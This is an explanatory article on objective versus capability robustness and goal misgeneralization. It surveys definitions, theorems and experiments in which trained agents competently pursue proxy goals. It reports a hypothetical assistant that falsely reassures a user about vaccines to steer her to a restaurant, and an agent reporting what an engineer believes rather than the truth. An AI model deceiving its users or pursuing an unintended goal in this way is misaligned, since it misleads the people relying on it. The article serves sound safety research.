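# Objective robustness and capability robustness: how AI systems can fail competently outside their training distribution

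## Two ways to fail outside the training distribution

Objective robustness and capability robustness are two properties that a trained AI system can keep or lose in situations that differ systematically from those in its training. Machine-learning researchers call such situations off-distribution. A system has capability robustness if it still acts competently in them, whatever its goal, and objective robustness if it still pursues the goal that its training rewarded. AI safety researchers drew the distinction mainly to describe systems that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal.

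Suppose an engineer trains an agent (a program that chooses one action after another) to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Training adjusts the agent to raise its reward, a numerical score it earns by reaching the cheese. The mazes vary, but the cheese is always in the top right corner. Eventually the agent reaches it quickly, even in mazes it hasn't seen before. If the engineer then moves the cheese, the agent may get stuck and shuffle back and forth between two walls, or it may walk efficiently to the empty top right corner. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) built such a maze in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and their agent went to the corner.

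The mazes with cheese in the corner are the agent's training distribution, the range of situations from which training drew its examples. The base objective is what the reward measures, which here is reaching the cheese. Reaching the corner is a proxy, a goal that coincides with the base objective in training but may not elsewhere. As long as the cheese was in the corner, an agent heading for the cheese and an agent heading for the corner received the same reward, so training could not favor one over the other. A system's behavioral objective is the objective it appears to be optimizing, judging by what it does. The agent that walks to the empty corner has the behavioral objective of reaching the corner, and its failure is an objective robustness failure. Koch and colleagues ascribe a behavioral objective only where doing so helps predict the system's behavior, so the agent shuffling between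 two walls does not get one, and its failure is a capability failure.

Researchers usually measure robustness by how much a system's performance on the base objective drops when it leaves the training distribution. If neither agent finds the cheese, the drop is the same, so the two agents are equally bad by this measure. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed replacing this single number with two axes, "something like 'capabilities' and 'alignment'".

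The idea came out of Mikulik's work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger on *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), a report about trained models that are themselves optimizers. A chess program, for instance, might learn to search through possible moves and evaluate each one. The report calls such a model a mesa-optimizer and the objective it optimizes for its mesa-objective. Training selects a mesa-optimizer for its performance on the base objective, so it should do well on the training distribution. Mikulik saw two ways for it to score badly off-distribution. It may break, or it may "robustly and competently" achieve something other than the base objective.

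One advantage of the single number is that anyone can compute it. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure his two axes and recommended the picture as an intuition. A commenter under *2-D Robustness* suggested measuring the capability axis by inferring a reward function from what the system does off-distribution, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to score as well on that function. More steps would mean that the original system had kept more competence. This method assumes that behavior reveals an objective, which is disputed.

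### Why competent failure looks worse

Mikulik thought the competent failure "in general more dangerous". He matched his two failure modes to the benign and malign failures that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had distinguished in 2018. In a benign failure, the system does not know how to handle a new situation and behaves erratically, or an attacker exploits its confusion. In a malign failure, it continues to competently pursue an unintended goal. Christiano worried more about malign failures because their errors push consistently in one direction, whereas a confused system does scattered harm without systematically working against what people value.

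The argument has three premises. First, AI systems will face situations unlike those they were trained on. Second, their capabilities can carry over to these situations while their objective does not. Third, a capable agent with the wrong objective can cause far worse outcomes than a confused one.

Few people would dispute that AI systems will face situations unlike those in their training. Koch and colleagues give the example of robots trained in simulation, which meet slightly different physics in the real world. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add in *Goal Misgeneralization* that every training run holds many features of the world fixed without anyone deciding so, such as cheap clean water and the absence of a major war or pandemic. They imagine an assistant that learned before Covid to arrange Alice's social life, mostly in restaurants. When the pandemic comes and Alice asks for a video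 call, the assistant persuades her to go to a restaurant by falsely reassuring her about what vaccines do.

It is not obvious why an agent's capabilities should generalize when its objective does not. Part of the answer is that many different goals require the same skill. An agent has to get past walls whether it is heading for cheese or for a corner. Varied mazes give it plenty of practice at this, but none at telling cheese from corner. Shah and colleagues explain more generally that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data and still differ on other data, and that which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings) and on chance, such as the random starting values.

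Koch and colleagues list three requirements for an objective robustness failure: training varied enough to produce robust skills, a proxy that roughly tracks the reward, and a new environment where the proxy and reward diverge. They consider the first two easy to meet, since almost any real task demands variety and complex environments contain many proxies. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness but produced humans who care about food, friendship and love. A taste for high-calorie food improved our ancestors' fitness but now often leads to obesity.

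All this shows that the failure can happen. As Shah and colleagues acknowledge, it does not predict whether a given training run will produce the intended objective or another one. They also deliberately built many of their examples to fail, so these provide little evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice.

Koch and colleagues write that a capable agent with the wrong objective can "visit arbitrarily bad states", whereas incompetence can at worst cause an accident, such as a self-driving car failing to brake. In a small demonstration by Shah and colleagues, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it faithfully and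 accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe every penalty. Doing nothing or acting at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The game's designers chose the size of the penalties, so the example illustrates the claim, but we can't infer from it how much worse competent failures are in other settings.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) mathematically model a world with limited resources in which a person cares about several attributes and the agent's objective includes only some of them. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete objective without limit drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

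Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two kinds of ignorance. Write p(o | π) for the probability that a policy π leads to an outcome o, and r(o) for the true worth of that outcome. An agent that knows nothing about either its environment or the true reward can achieve at best

V₀ = sup over π of E[ Σ p(o | π) r(o) ], with the sum running over all outcomes.

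An agent can also know its environment thoroughly but optimize a reward function that carries no information about r. V̄ is the best expected worth such an agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues are interested in cases where V̄ is far below V₀. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images might make the world uninhabitable.

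Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between V₀ and half a standard deviation above V̄. Under the paper's conditions, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to perform below that threshold, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about r. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still yields something useful.

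This adds less to the third premise than it may seem to. The threshold never lies above V₀, so the best ignorant policy is safe by definition. The theorem adds the other half, that competence with a poor objective ends badly. Both pieces of mathematics also concern objectives that a designer got wrong, whereas the reward in the cheese maze is correct. But how the agent came to optimize its objective matters little here, because the damage depends on what it optimizes.

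One objection is that incompetence can also be catastrophic. A reviewer of Hubinger's later definitions gave the example of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a transformative AI that is not aligned with human interests. Nothing is wrong with the researcher's objective, but the result could be as bad as any malign failure. Christiano had similarly allowed that benign failures, like human incompetence, may threaten human existence when the stakes are high.

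The objection does limit the premise. "The worst that can happen is an accident" is reassuring about a car, but much less so about a system that controls something millions of lives depend on. The premise still holds when the stakes are equal, because a system that steers towards a bad state will reach it more reliably than one that blunders with the same access to the world. The researcher in the example is also not generally incompetent. Someone who can build transformative AI is extremely able, and the mistake is so large because that ability is combined with a failure of foresight.

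Christiano had a related worry about his own distinction, which was that a benign mistake in one part of a system can make the whole system fail in a malign way. For example, a system might predict what a person prefers and then search all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction is an ordinary lapse of competence, but it would direct a powerful search toward something the person does not want.

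If the comparison holds, more robustness is not always better. Mikulik himself concluded that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts which state will follow from an action, and a reward model estimates how much reward a state brings. The agent imagines sequences of actions, scores them and picks the best. A better transition model will probably reduce capability failures, because the agent's predictions come true more often. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, such as having learned in our maze to score the corner instead of the cheese, a better transition model gets the agent to the corner by a shorter route. This would ordinarily count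 as better generalization, but it does not correct the objective and may do harm.

A commenter on *2-D Robustness* expected scale to have the same lopsided effect, with capability failures tending to disappear as models grow and alignment failures getting worse. If so, knowing which kind of failure has occurred can help researchers decide where to direct their effort.

### Hubinger's definitions

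Mikulik's note was about mesa-optimizers and did not define "alignment". In November 2020, Evan Hubinger published definitions meant to clear up the confusion about these terms. Koch and colleagues credit him with the term "objective robustness".

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. |
| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with humans. |
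| Outer alignment | All models that perform optimally on the objective function, given perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned. |
| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioral objective is impact aligned with the base objective. |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioral objective even off-distribution. |
| Inner alignment | The optimal policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective. |

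"Optimal policy" here means roughly how the agent would behave if it never made a mistake. The definitions that concern objectives therefore exclude mistakes, which all fall under capability robustness. "Infinite data" is a little misleading. Hubinger explained that he meant optimal performance on every input the model ever receives, in use as well as in training, so a model that had only memorized its training examples would not qualify.

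Three implications connect the terms:

1. Inner alignment implies objective robustness.
2. Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment.
3. Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment.

Suppose the maze agent is a mesa-optimizer that plans its route by search. The objective it appears to pursue should then match the one it searches for. If it searches for cheese, it will appear to pursue cheese wherever the cheese lies, which is objective robustness. Suppose also that the reward captures what the engineer cares about, so that an agent that did perfectly by the reward would do nothing the engineer regrets. This is outer alignment, and together with objective robustness it means that people can endorse the agent's apparent objective. If the agent is also good at pursuing that objective in unfamiliar mazes, its actions will be acceptable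 too.

The reviewer's well-meaning researcher is a problem for the last step. The researcher has good intentions by stipulation, yet the outcome is a catastrophe, so under Hubinger's scheme the researcher must lack capability robustness. The reviewer could not see in what sense. Hubinger's definition requires an agent to perform "well" off-distribution but sets no standard for doing so. It must also implicitly restrict the new situations, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out any method that does well on every conceivable problem. Arguably, a person who wants a good future and helps to end it has performed very badly by their own standards. But if performing well has to include not causing disasters by oversight, the implication is nearly true by definition.

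Inner alignment is sufficient for objective robustness but not necessary, because many systems may not be mesa-optimizers at all. Our maze agent might contain no search and no stored representation of a goal, just a large stock of learned responses that link patterns of walls to turns. Those responses could still take it to the top right corner of maze after maze. Such an agent has no mesa-objective, so inner alignment does not apply to it. It does have a behavioral objective, since "it goes to the top right corner" predicts its movements very well. Once the cheese moves, that objective no longer agrees with the reward, and the agent fails in objective robustness by going to the empty corner, just as it would if it had planned its route.

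### The change of name

Before 2020, "inner alignment" was used for both objective robustness and the narrower problem of aligning mesa-optimizers. In 2019, Hubinger wrote that inner alignment fails when capabilities generalize but the objective does not, which is a failure of objective robustness under his later definitions. The 2020 scheme restricted "inner alignment" to mesa-optimizers and used "objective robustness" for the broader problem.

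That name was also soon replaced. Shah and colleagues called the failure "goal misgeneralization", and the paper on the maze experiments, with Langosco as first author, used the new term in its title when it appeared at a conference in 2022. Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, whereas the 2021 paper had dealt only with reinforcement learning, and that would make no assumption about internal search. They also wanted to distinguish the failure from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a reward that the designers got wrong. In their cases the feedback was correct, but more than one goal fitted it. On their account, the fault lies in how the system generalizes from training to new situations, which is why the word "misgeneralization" fits.

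The newer term, "goal misgeneralization", is now the more common one. It appears in the title of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists it with goal misspecification as one of two general routes to misaligned AI.

The new definition is also slightly stricter than the old. Shah and colleagues require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would get it to perform the task well. If the engineer could not quickly retrain the maze agent to head for the moved cheese, Shah and colleagues would classify its walk to the corner as a capability failure. Under the definition Koch and colleagues used in 2021, it would still be a failure of objective robustness.

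## Can a system's objective be separated from its capability?

Suppose the engineer moves the cheese, and the maze agent walks into a wall and stays there. Its behavior fits two explanations. The agent may have the goal of reaching the cheese and be failing, which would be a capability failure, or it may have the goal of standing at that wall and be succeeding.

Koch and Langosco, who worked on the maze experiments, raised this problem themselves in 2021. They took a system's behavioral objective to be whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, would recover. An observer who assumes that the agent acts optimally can always find a reward function that makes standing at the wall the best possible choice. Every agent then performs perfectly on its own behavioral objective, on and off the training distribution, and this rules out capability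 failures by definition. The recovered objective is also of little use, because it only restates what the agent does in every situation, and anyone who knew that would already know whether the agent was safe.

The observer could instead allow for mistakes. Perhaps the agent wants the cheese but can't find its way around this wall. An agent can then fail at its own objective, which preserves the distinction between objective and capability, but someone has to decide whether a given behavior is a mistake or a strange preference. Koch and Langosco found it very unclear how to do so.

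A third option is to judge capability by the base objective, so that an agent is capable if it gets the cheese. This avoids having to infer the agent's objective. But it also makes every capability failure an objective robustness failure, because an agent that can't get the cheese doesn't behave as if it is optimizing for cheese, so its behavioral objective differs from the base objective.

### What behavior alone cannot settle

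*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a general version of the problem. The paper considers an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by watching them, when the person makes systematic errors, but the mathematics applies to any policy. It describes the person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy π = p(R) and wants to recover p and R separately.

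For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behavior by itself therefore places no restriction on the reward. At least four explanations fit the agent at the wall:

- The agent wants nothing. Its reward is zero everywhere, and its planner produces these movements regardless.
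- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for the move it actually makes in each state and 0 for any other, and its planner greedily picks the highest immediate reward.
- The agent hates everything it does. The reward has the opposite sign, and the planner always picks the worst option.
- The agent wants the cheese and navigates badly.

Watching the agent for longer would not resolve the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment.

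Choosing the simplest explanation looks unlikely to solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits must be enough to compute the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the policy. The first three explanations on the list are close to this minimum because they consist of the policy plus a few simple operations. The sensible explanation has to describe real desires and real errors separately, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue takes a longer program. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also gives an explanation of about the same length with the opposite desires. Part of the argument is only semi-formal because the lengths depend on the programming language.

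They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which cannot be learned from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

### Evidence from outside the behavior

A commenter on Mikulik's note asked why robustness should be described with two axes instead of one if a policy cannot be split into a planner and a reward. Another commenter replied that the theorem rules out the split only when no further assumptions are made, and that people usually have more information than behavior alone.

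Some robots, for example, plan by search using a reward function that an engineer wrote by hand, so nobody has to infer their objective. Such a robot may still do badly in an unfamiliar setting because finding a good plan is too hard for its search algorithm. An observer who assumed that the robot planned optimally would then infer the wrong reward function. This is a capability failure without an objective robustness failure, so objective and capability can be separated in at least some systems.

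Most trained networks don't contain an explicitly written reward function, but researchers can experiment on them. The same commenter suggested training the network a little further, known as fine-tuning, or changing its prompt. If the stuck agent walks to the cheese after a handful of examples, it probably already had the skill, but if it needs as much training as a new agent, it probably didn't. The theorem doesn't exclude this evidence because the policy alone doesn't contain it. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because a small defect in navigation might be as quick to fix as a misdirected goal.

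The retraining measure proposed under Mikulik's note counts the training steps a fresh system needs to match the original on the inferred reward, which avoids the question of the agent's actual objective. The measure would rank an agent that can reach the top right corner of any maze far above one that stands at a wall, even if each achieves its own objective perfectly. A fresh system would quickly learn to stand at a wall but would need far longer to learn to reach the corner.

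This measure's weakness is that it depends on the reward the observer infers. Suppose an agent makes an arbitrary move in each of ten thousand states, and the observer infers a reward for exactly those moves. A fresh system would take a long time to memorize them, so the erratic agent would score as highly capable. To avoid this, the observer has to consider only fairly simple objectives, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

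Researchers could also look inside the system. Suppose the maze agent plans with a transition model and a reward model, like the agent that Ngo and colleagues describe. If its reward model gives the cheese the highest score but its transition model wrongly predicts that it can walk through walls, the agent is seeking the cheese and is mistaken about how to reach it. If the reward model scores the wall highest, the agent has reached its goal. For a system built this way, inspecting the two models would show which explanation is correct. Koch and Langosco thought that the concept of an objective was most useful for systems that plan around goals they represent internally. They warned that powerful systems might instead run on a complicated mix of heuristics that happened to work in training, in which case there may be no separate goal to find.

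Rohin Shah, later a lead author of the goal misgeneralization paper, preferred to prioritize generalization over objectives. His approach requires developers to get the behavior they want on the training distribution and then ensure that the model never behaves catastrophically on any input. Neither task requires identifying the model's goal. Koch and Langosco combined this approach with a spectrum that runs from models that become inept in new situations to models that stay competent but act against their designers' intentions. They admitted that the boundary was fuzzy but kept the distinction because competent failures worried them most.

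A spectrum is enough to classify the agent that walks to the empty corner, but cases in the middle still require judgment. Koch and Langosco conceded that even their own agents could be described as never having learned the skill of pursuing the reward, but they found it more natural to say that the agents had learned to get around obstacles and were heading for the wrong place. Similar disputes arise over deployed systems. One researcher interviewed for *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) called it a matter of judgment whether a language model's falsehoods are specification gaming or a capability failure.

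The distinction can still be meaningful despite this objection, but anyone who draws it has to make assumptions beyond the system's behavior. Three groups of researchers have written definitions that add such assumptions in different ways.

### Agents and devices

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) attribute a goal to a system only if doing so predicts its behavior better than a fixed rule would. They took the idea from *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), who based it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically, as we do with a planet's orbit, and explaining it by beliefs and goals, as we usually do with an animal's behavior. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if we describe directly how it maps inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by the function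 it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behavior alone.

Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states and actions that a system goes through. Langosco and colleagues calculate how likely τ is under a mixture of agents with different reward functions R, and under a mixture of devices d:

P_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), with the sum running over all candidate reward functions,

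P_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), with the sum running over all candidate devices.

The weights η are prior probabilities, meaning how plausible each reward function or device is before anyone sees the behavior. An objective robustness failure occurs when the system earns low reward in the new environment and P_agent(τ) is on average greater than P_device(τ).

They tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They generated the trajectories by rule instead of training agents. To imitate an objective robustness failure, they moved the goal and drew the shortest path to its old position. To imitate a capability failure, they assumed a system that had memorized one route and started it somewhere else. The system moved at random for 50 steps, unless it crossed the memorized route, which it then followed to the goal. In the table, a smaller negative logarithm means a more likely trajectory.

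| Trajectory | −log P_agent | −log P_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, reached | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, system walks to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, system walks to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, system wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

For the system that walks to the old position, the logarithms differ by 15.9, so the trajectory is about e^15.9, or eight million, times likelier under the agent mixture. For the wandering system, they differ by 3 in the other direction, so the trajectory is about 20 times likelier under the device mixture. If agents and devices were equally probable beforehand, the wandering system would have a probability of 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.047, of being an agent. The published figure is 0.0674, which corresponds to a difference of 2.63 rather than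 3. Rounding explains the discrepancy, since 72 and 69 are whole numbers. Appendix B.1 of the paper gives uniform priors over the goals and over the devices but no prior for agents against devices, so the even odds are an assumption, though one that fits the published figure.

The wandering system is less device-like than its label suggests. Fifty random choices among four directions have a probability of 4^−50, whose negative natural logarithm is 69.3, so the device mixture predicted the wandering about as well as pure chance would. Both mixtures allow for random moves, and the device mixture did slightly better on behavior that neither could explain.

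The same calculation applies to the agent at the wall. A device in this experiment registers only what kind of cell lies ahead (empty, wall, start or goal) and responds with one of four moves. One in sixteen such devices goes right both when the cell ahead is empty and when it is a wall, while standing at one particular square is one of several hundred possible goals. If the system walked straight to the right and stayed at the wall, the device mixture would explain this better than the agent mixture, and the behavior would count as a capability failure. If it found its way around obstacles to the same square from many starting points, the agent mixture would be the better explanation.

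This avoids the collapse because Langosco and colleagues decided in advance which goals an agent may have and how it pursues them. Each candidate goal is to reach one square, and the agent heads there with some random missteps. These normative assumptions are easy to accept on a small grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments a useful prior over objectives is hard to define and the computation soon becomes intractable. They proposed a plausible objective for each agent they trained and did not compute the mixtures.

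### The ability to do the intended task

Shah and colleagues define both goals and capabilities by the tasks a system performs. A model's behavior is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning. In an objective robustness failure, the behavior is consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one, although quick tuning would get the model to do the intended task. The tuning may be fine-tuning on a small amount of data or just a better prompt, and it only has to be quick compared with training from scratch.

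This makes evidence from fine-tuning and prompting part of the definition. It also works for language models, whose possible reward functions nobody can list. If tuning fails to get the stuck agent to the cheese, the agent is treated as lacking the capability, so there is no need to determine whether reaching the wall was its objective.

If a little tuning does get the agent there, the earlier question comes up again, because the agent is also perfectly good at standing at the wall. Shah and colleagues address this by choosing only examples with "some non-trivial task on which the model achieves a near-optimal score". Standing still is presumably trivial, but they give no test for triviality. They also don't specify how quick the tuning must be or how well the model must perform afterwards, so two researchers with different fine-tuning budgets could classify the same failure differently.

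### Optimal behavior for another utility

Friedl, Ward and colleagues give the strictest definition of the three in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which is about training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers can't observe. They call an agent robustly capable with respect to a utility on a set of situations if its policy is optimal for that utility in each of them. An agent misgeneralizes if it is robustly capable with respect to the training utility U in training, but in new situations is robustly capable with respect to some other utility Ũ and its policies are "very suboptimal" for U.

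The paper proves a lemma about when training leaves this possibility open. Training is ambiguous between the utilities U and Ũ if they have the same optimal policies in every training situation. The utilities diverge substantially if, in some other situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. In the maze, U rewards reaching the cheese and Ũ rewards reaching the corner. While the cheese is in the corner, the shortest path there is optimal for both.

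An agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere is also optimal for U in training, because the two objectives have the same optimal policies there. Once the cheese moves, the agent goes to the corner and does very badly on U. If the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce this one. The lemma therefore shows that ambiguous training cannot rule out an objective robustness failure, even if the feedback is always correct.

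Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every training label is right, an agent that reports whether the code is correct earns the same reward as one that reports what the engineer would conclude. Training may have produced either agent, and their reports would differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

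The lemma applies to methods that could, for all the developers know, produce any agent that is optimal in training. It does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods have inductive biases, and the lemma would not apply to a method that reliably favored the intended goal.

The definition is also too strict, because it requires optimal behavior. An agent that nearly always walks to the empty corner but occasionally gets stuck would not qualify. It is too loose as well, because it places no limit on Ũ. A utility of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so an agent that wanders at random and never finds the cheese could satisfy the definition. The lemma's condition that the utilities diverge substantially would exclude that case, but it would not exclude a utility that rewards reaching the cheese when it is in the corner and reaching the wall when it isn't. The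 agent at the wall is optimal for that utility, which is the collapse that Koch and Langosco described. The lemma still holds, because its proof only needs one suitable Ũ to exist, but the definition can't be used to classify actual failures unless someone restricts the utilities.

### How low is low reward?

All three definitions require the system to do badly on the intended objective, but none gives a threshold. Friedl and colleagues write "very suboptimal" without giving a number. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the same criticism of the other two definitions: Langosco and colleagues formalize goal-directedness but not low reward, and Shah and colleagues specify no reference value, although they compare two of their agents with a random policy.

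A comparison with the best possible performance is a poor guide, because a system can fall well short of it and still do some good. Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The baseline value V_base is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value V_orth is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, which is usually much worse, since people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

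V ≤ η V_orth + (1 − η) V_base.

In the paper's small gridworld, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a value of 3.9 or lower is catastrophic to degree one half. A robot that knocks over a vase scores slightly below the baseline, which is harmful but far from catastrophic.

By this standard, the agent that walks to the empty corner does no harm. It earns nothing, but nobody would have reached the cheese without an agent either. Shah and colleagues' agent, which followed its partner through the spheres in the wrong order, fell below the baseline because it collected penalties that an idle agent would have avoided. Both are objective robustness failures under the definitions of Langosco and Shah, so the term covers harmful failures as well as merely useless ones.

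## Experiments in which agents stayed capable and pursued the wrong objective

The cheese maze was one of four experiments by Koch and colleagues. All four used a correct reward and were adapted from Procgen, a set of simple video games in which a program generates the levels. An agent that sees only a few levels can memorize a sequence of moves, and would then fail after any change because it lacks the skills to play. Most agents in the experiments trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, so they had to learn skills that work in new levels.

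| Game | Source of reward in training | Change in the test | Behavior in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | A coin at the right-hand end of the level | The coin is in a random place | Runs to the end, often past the coin |
| Maze I | Cheese in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Goes to the top right corner |
| Maze II | A yellow line in a random place | The maze holds a yellow gem and a red line | Chooses the yellow gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
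| Keys and Chests | Opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collects keys it has no use for |

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. After Koch and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided the hazards but collected the coin only by accident.

Agents often get the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, describes an agent with the same amount of training that got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested their agent with an invisible coin. It earned almost the same reward whether or not the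 coin was visible, so it was probably hitting the coin by chance on its way to the end.

For comparison, Langosco and colleagues produced a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the images the agent sees.

The agent's network outputs a policy, which chooses the next move, and a value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Training uses the value estimate to improve the policy, but the agent doesn't use it to choose moves. The value estimate had learned to favor the wall at the end of the level. In the test levels, it rose sharply when the agent was about to reach the wall, and the coin affected it much less. But the policy had learned to go right rather than to head for the wall. When it was possible to pass through the wall, the agent did so in all 114 cases.

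Earlier interpretability work on another CoinRun agent had found that its value estimate responded positively to the coin in ordinary levels. Koch and colleagues put that agent into their modified levels, and it ran past the coin too. Looking inside an agent to find its objective can therefore mislead, since a researcher who relied on the value estimate would have predicted that this agent would go for the coin.

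The wall result also casts some doubt on the description of the agent's objective as getting to the end of the level. "Keep going right" is closer to a fixed rule than to a goal, and the comparison of agents with devices is meant to distinguish the two. The maze agent more clearly pursues a goal, because it often has to move left or down to reach the top right corner.

### Colors, shapes and keys

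Koch and colleagues suspected that the first two agents had learned to pursue a position because positions are simple to act on. Maze II places the objects randomly, so the agent can't rely on position. When it had to choose between the color and the shape of its training object, the agent usually chose color.

Whether this is a failure is debatable, because nothing in training indicated whether the reward was for yellow things or for lines. The designers would be disappointed only if they had wanted lines. Maze II is better evidence about this network's inductive biases than about wrong objectives.

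In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses up one key for each chest it opens. In a training level with, say, three keys and six chests, the agent can open only three chests, so it needs every key. In a test level with six keys and three chests, three of the keys are useless, but the agent goes out of its way to collect all six before it opens the last chest.

Most of these detours reduce the agent's discounted reward only slightly. Training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 50-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by about 5%. But the agent earned much less reward on the test levels than in training. One reason may be that it sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys that the game displays in the corner of the screen. This behavior is a failure of both objective robustness, because the agent pursues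 keys instead of chests, and capability robustness, because it mistakes a display for a key.

### Both failures in one agent

The agent that visits colored spheres is stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody designed it to fail. Another research team had built it to study whether agents can learn by watching others. In training, its expert partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent had to remember the order. It earned reward only for its own visits, but it was also trained separately to predict where the partner was, which may have made following easier to learn.

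Shah and colleagues disrupted the agent's navigation when they flipped its view. When they paired it with a misleading partner instead, the agent could still navigate as well as before, but following the partner lowered its score. Across 100 random worlds with that partner, the agent scored far worse on average than a policy of random moves.

This is a clear objective robustness failure under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the agent earns low reward and the description "it follows its partner" predicts its movements well. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent could do the intended task after a little tuning. With a misleading partner, the intended task is to notice the penalties, stop following and find the right order by trial and error. Shah and colleagues don't show that the agent has the skill to explore like this, so the case is less certain under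 their definition than they describe.

### Why an agent might learn the proxy

Varied training and a proxy that later comes apart from the reward make an objective robustness failure possible, but an agent in those conditions could still learn the intended objective. Koch and colleagues list several factors that could favor the proxy, drawing on *Risks from Learned Optimization*:

- The proxy is simpler than the reward. "Go right" does not require the agent to recognize a coin.
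- The reward is rare and the proxy is frequent. The coin comes once per level, but the agent can make progress to the right at almost every step.
- The reward is hard to predict without the proxy, which is itself easy to predict.

They add that a larger network may make the failure less likely when the reward is hard to predict, because it can model the reward better. Mikulik's commenter, by contrast, expected alignment failures to get worse with scale. The four experiments don't settle this because they did not vary these factors one at a time.

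The CoinRun agent could not tell from training whether the coin or the end of the level mattered, so a skeptic might say it did nothing wrong. Koch and colleagues accept this description but argue that it is what makes the problem hard, since realistic environments will contain similar coincidences.

An agent can learn the wrong objective even when its training rewards partly distinguish that objective from the intended one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples, each worth 1 point, while monsters chased it. The agent lost 1 point when it collided with a monster, unless it carried a shield, which destroyed the monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected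 fewer apples. In training it had earned points for apples and never for shields, so its rewards contained the information it needed. But an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in 25 steps that training did not correct it.

### More varied training

The obvious remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. Koch and colleagues trained further CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. They counted an objective failure when the agent missed the coin and reached the end, and a capability failure when it died or got stuck before reaching either. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels cut objective failures to about a third.

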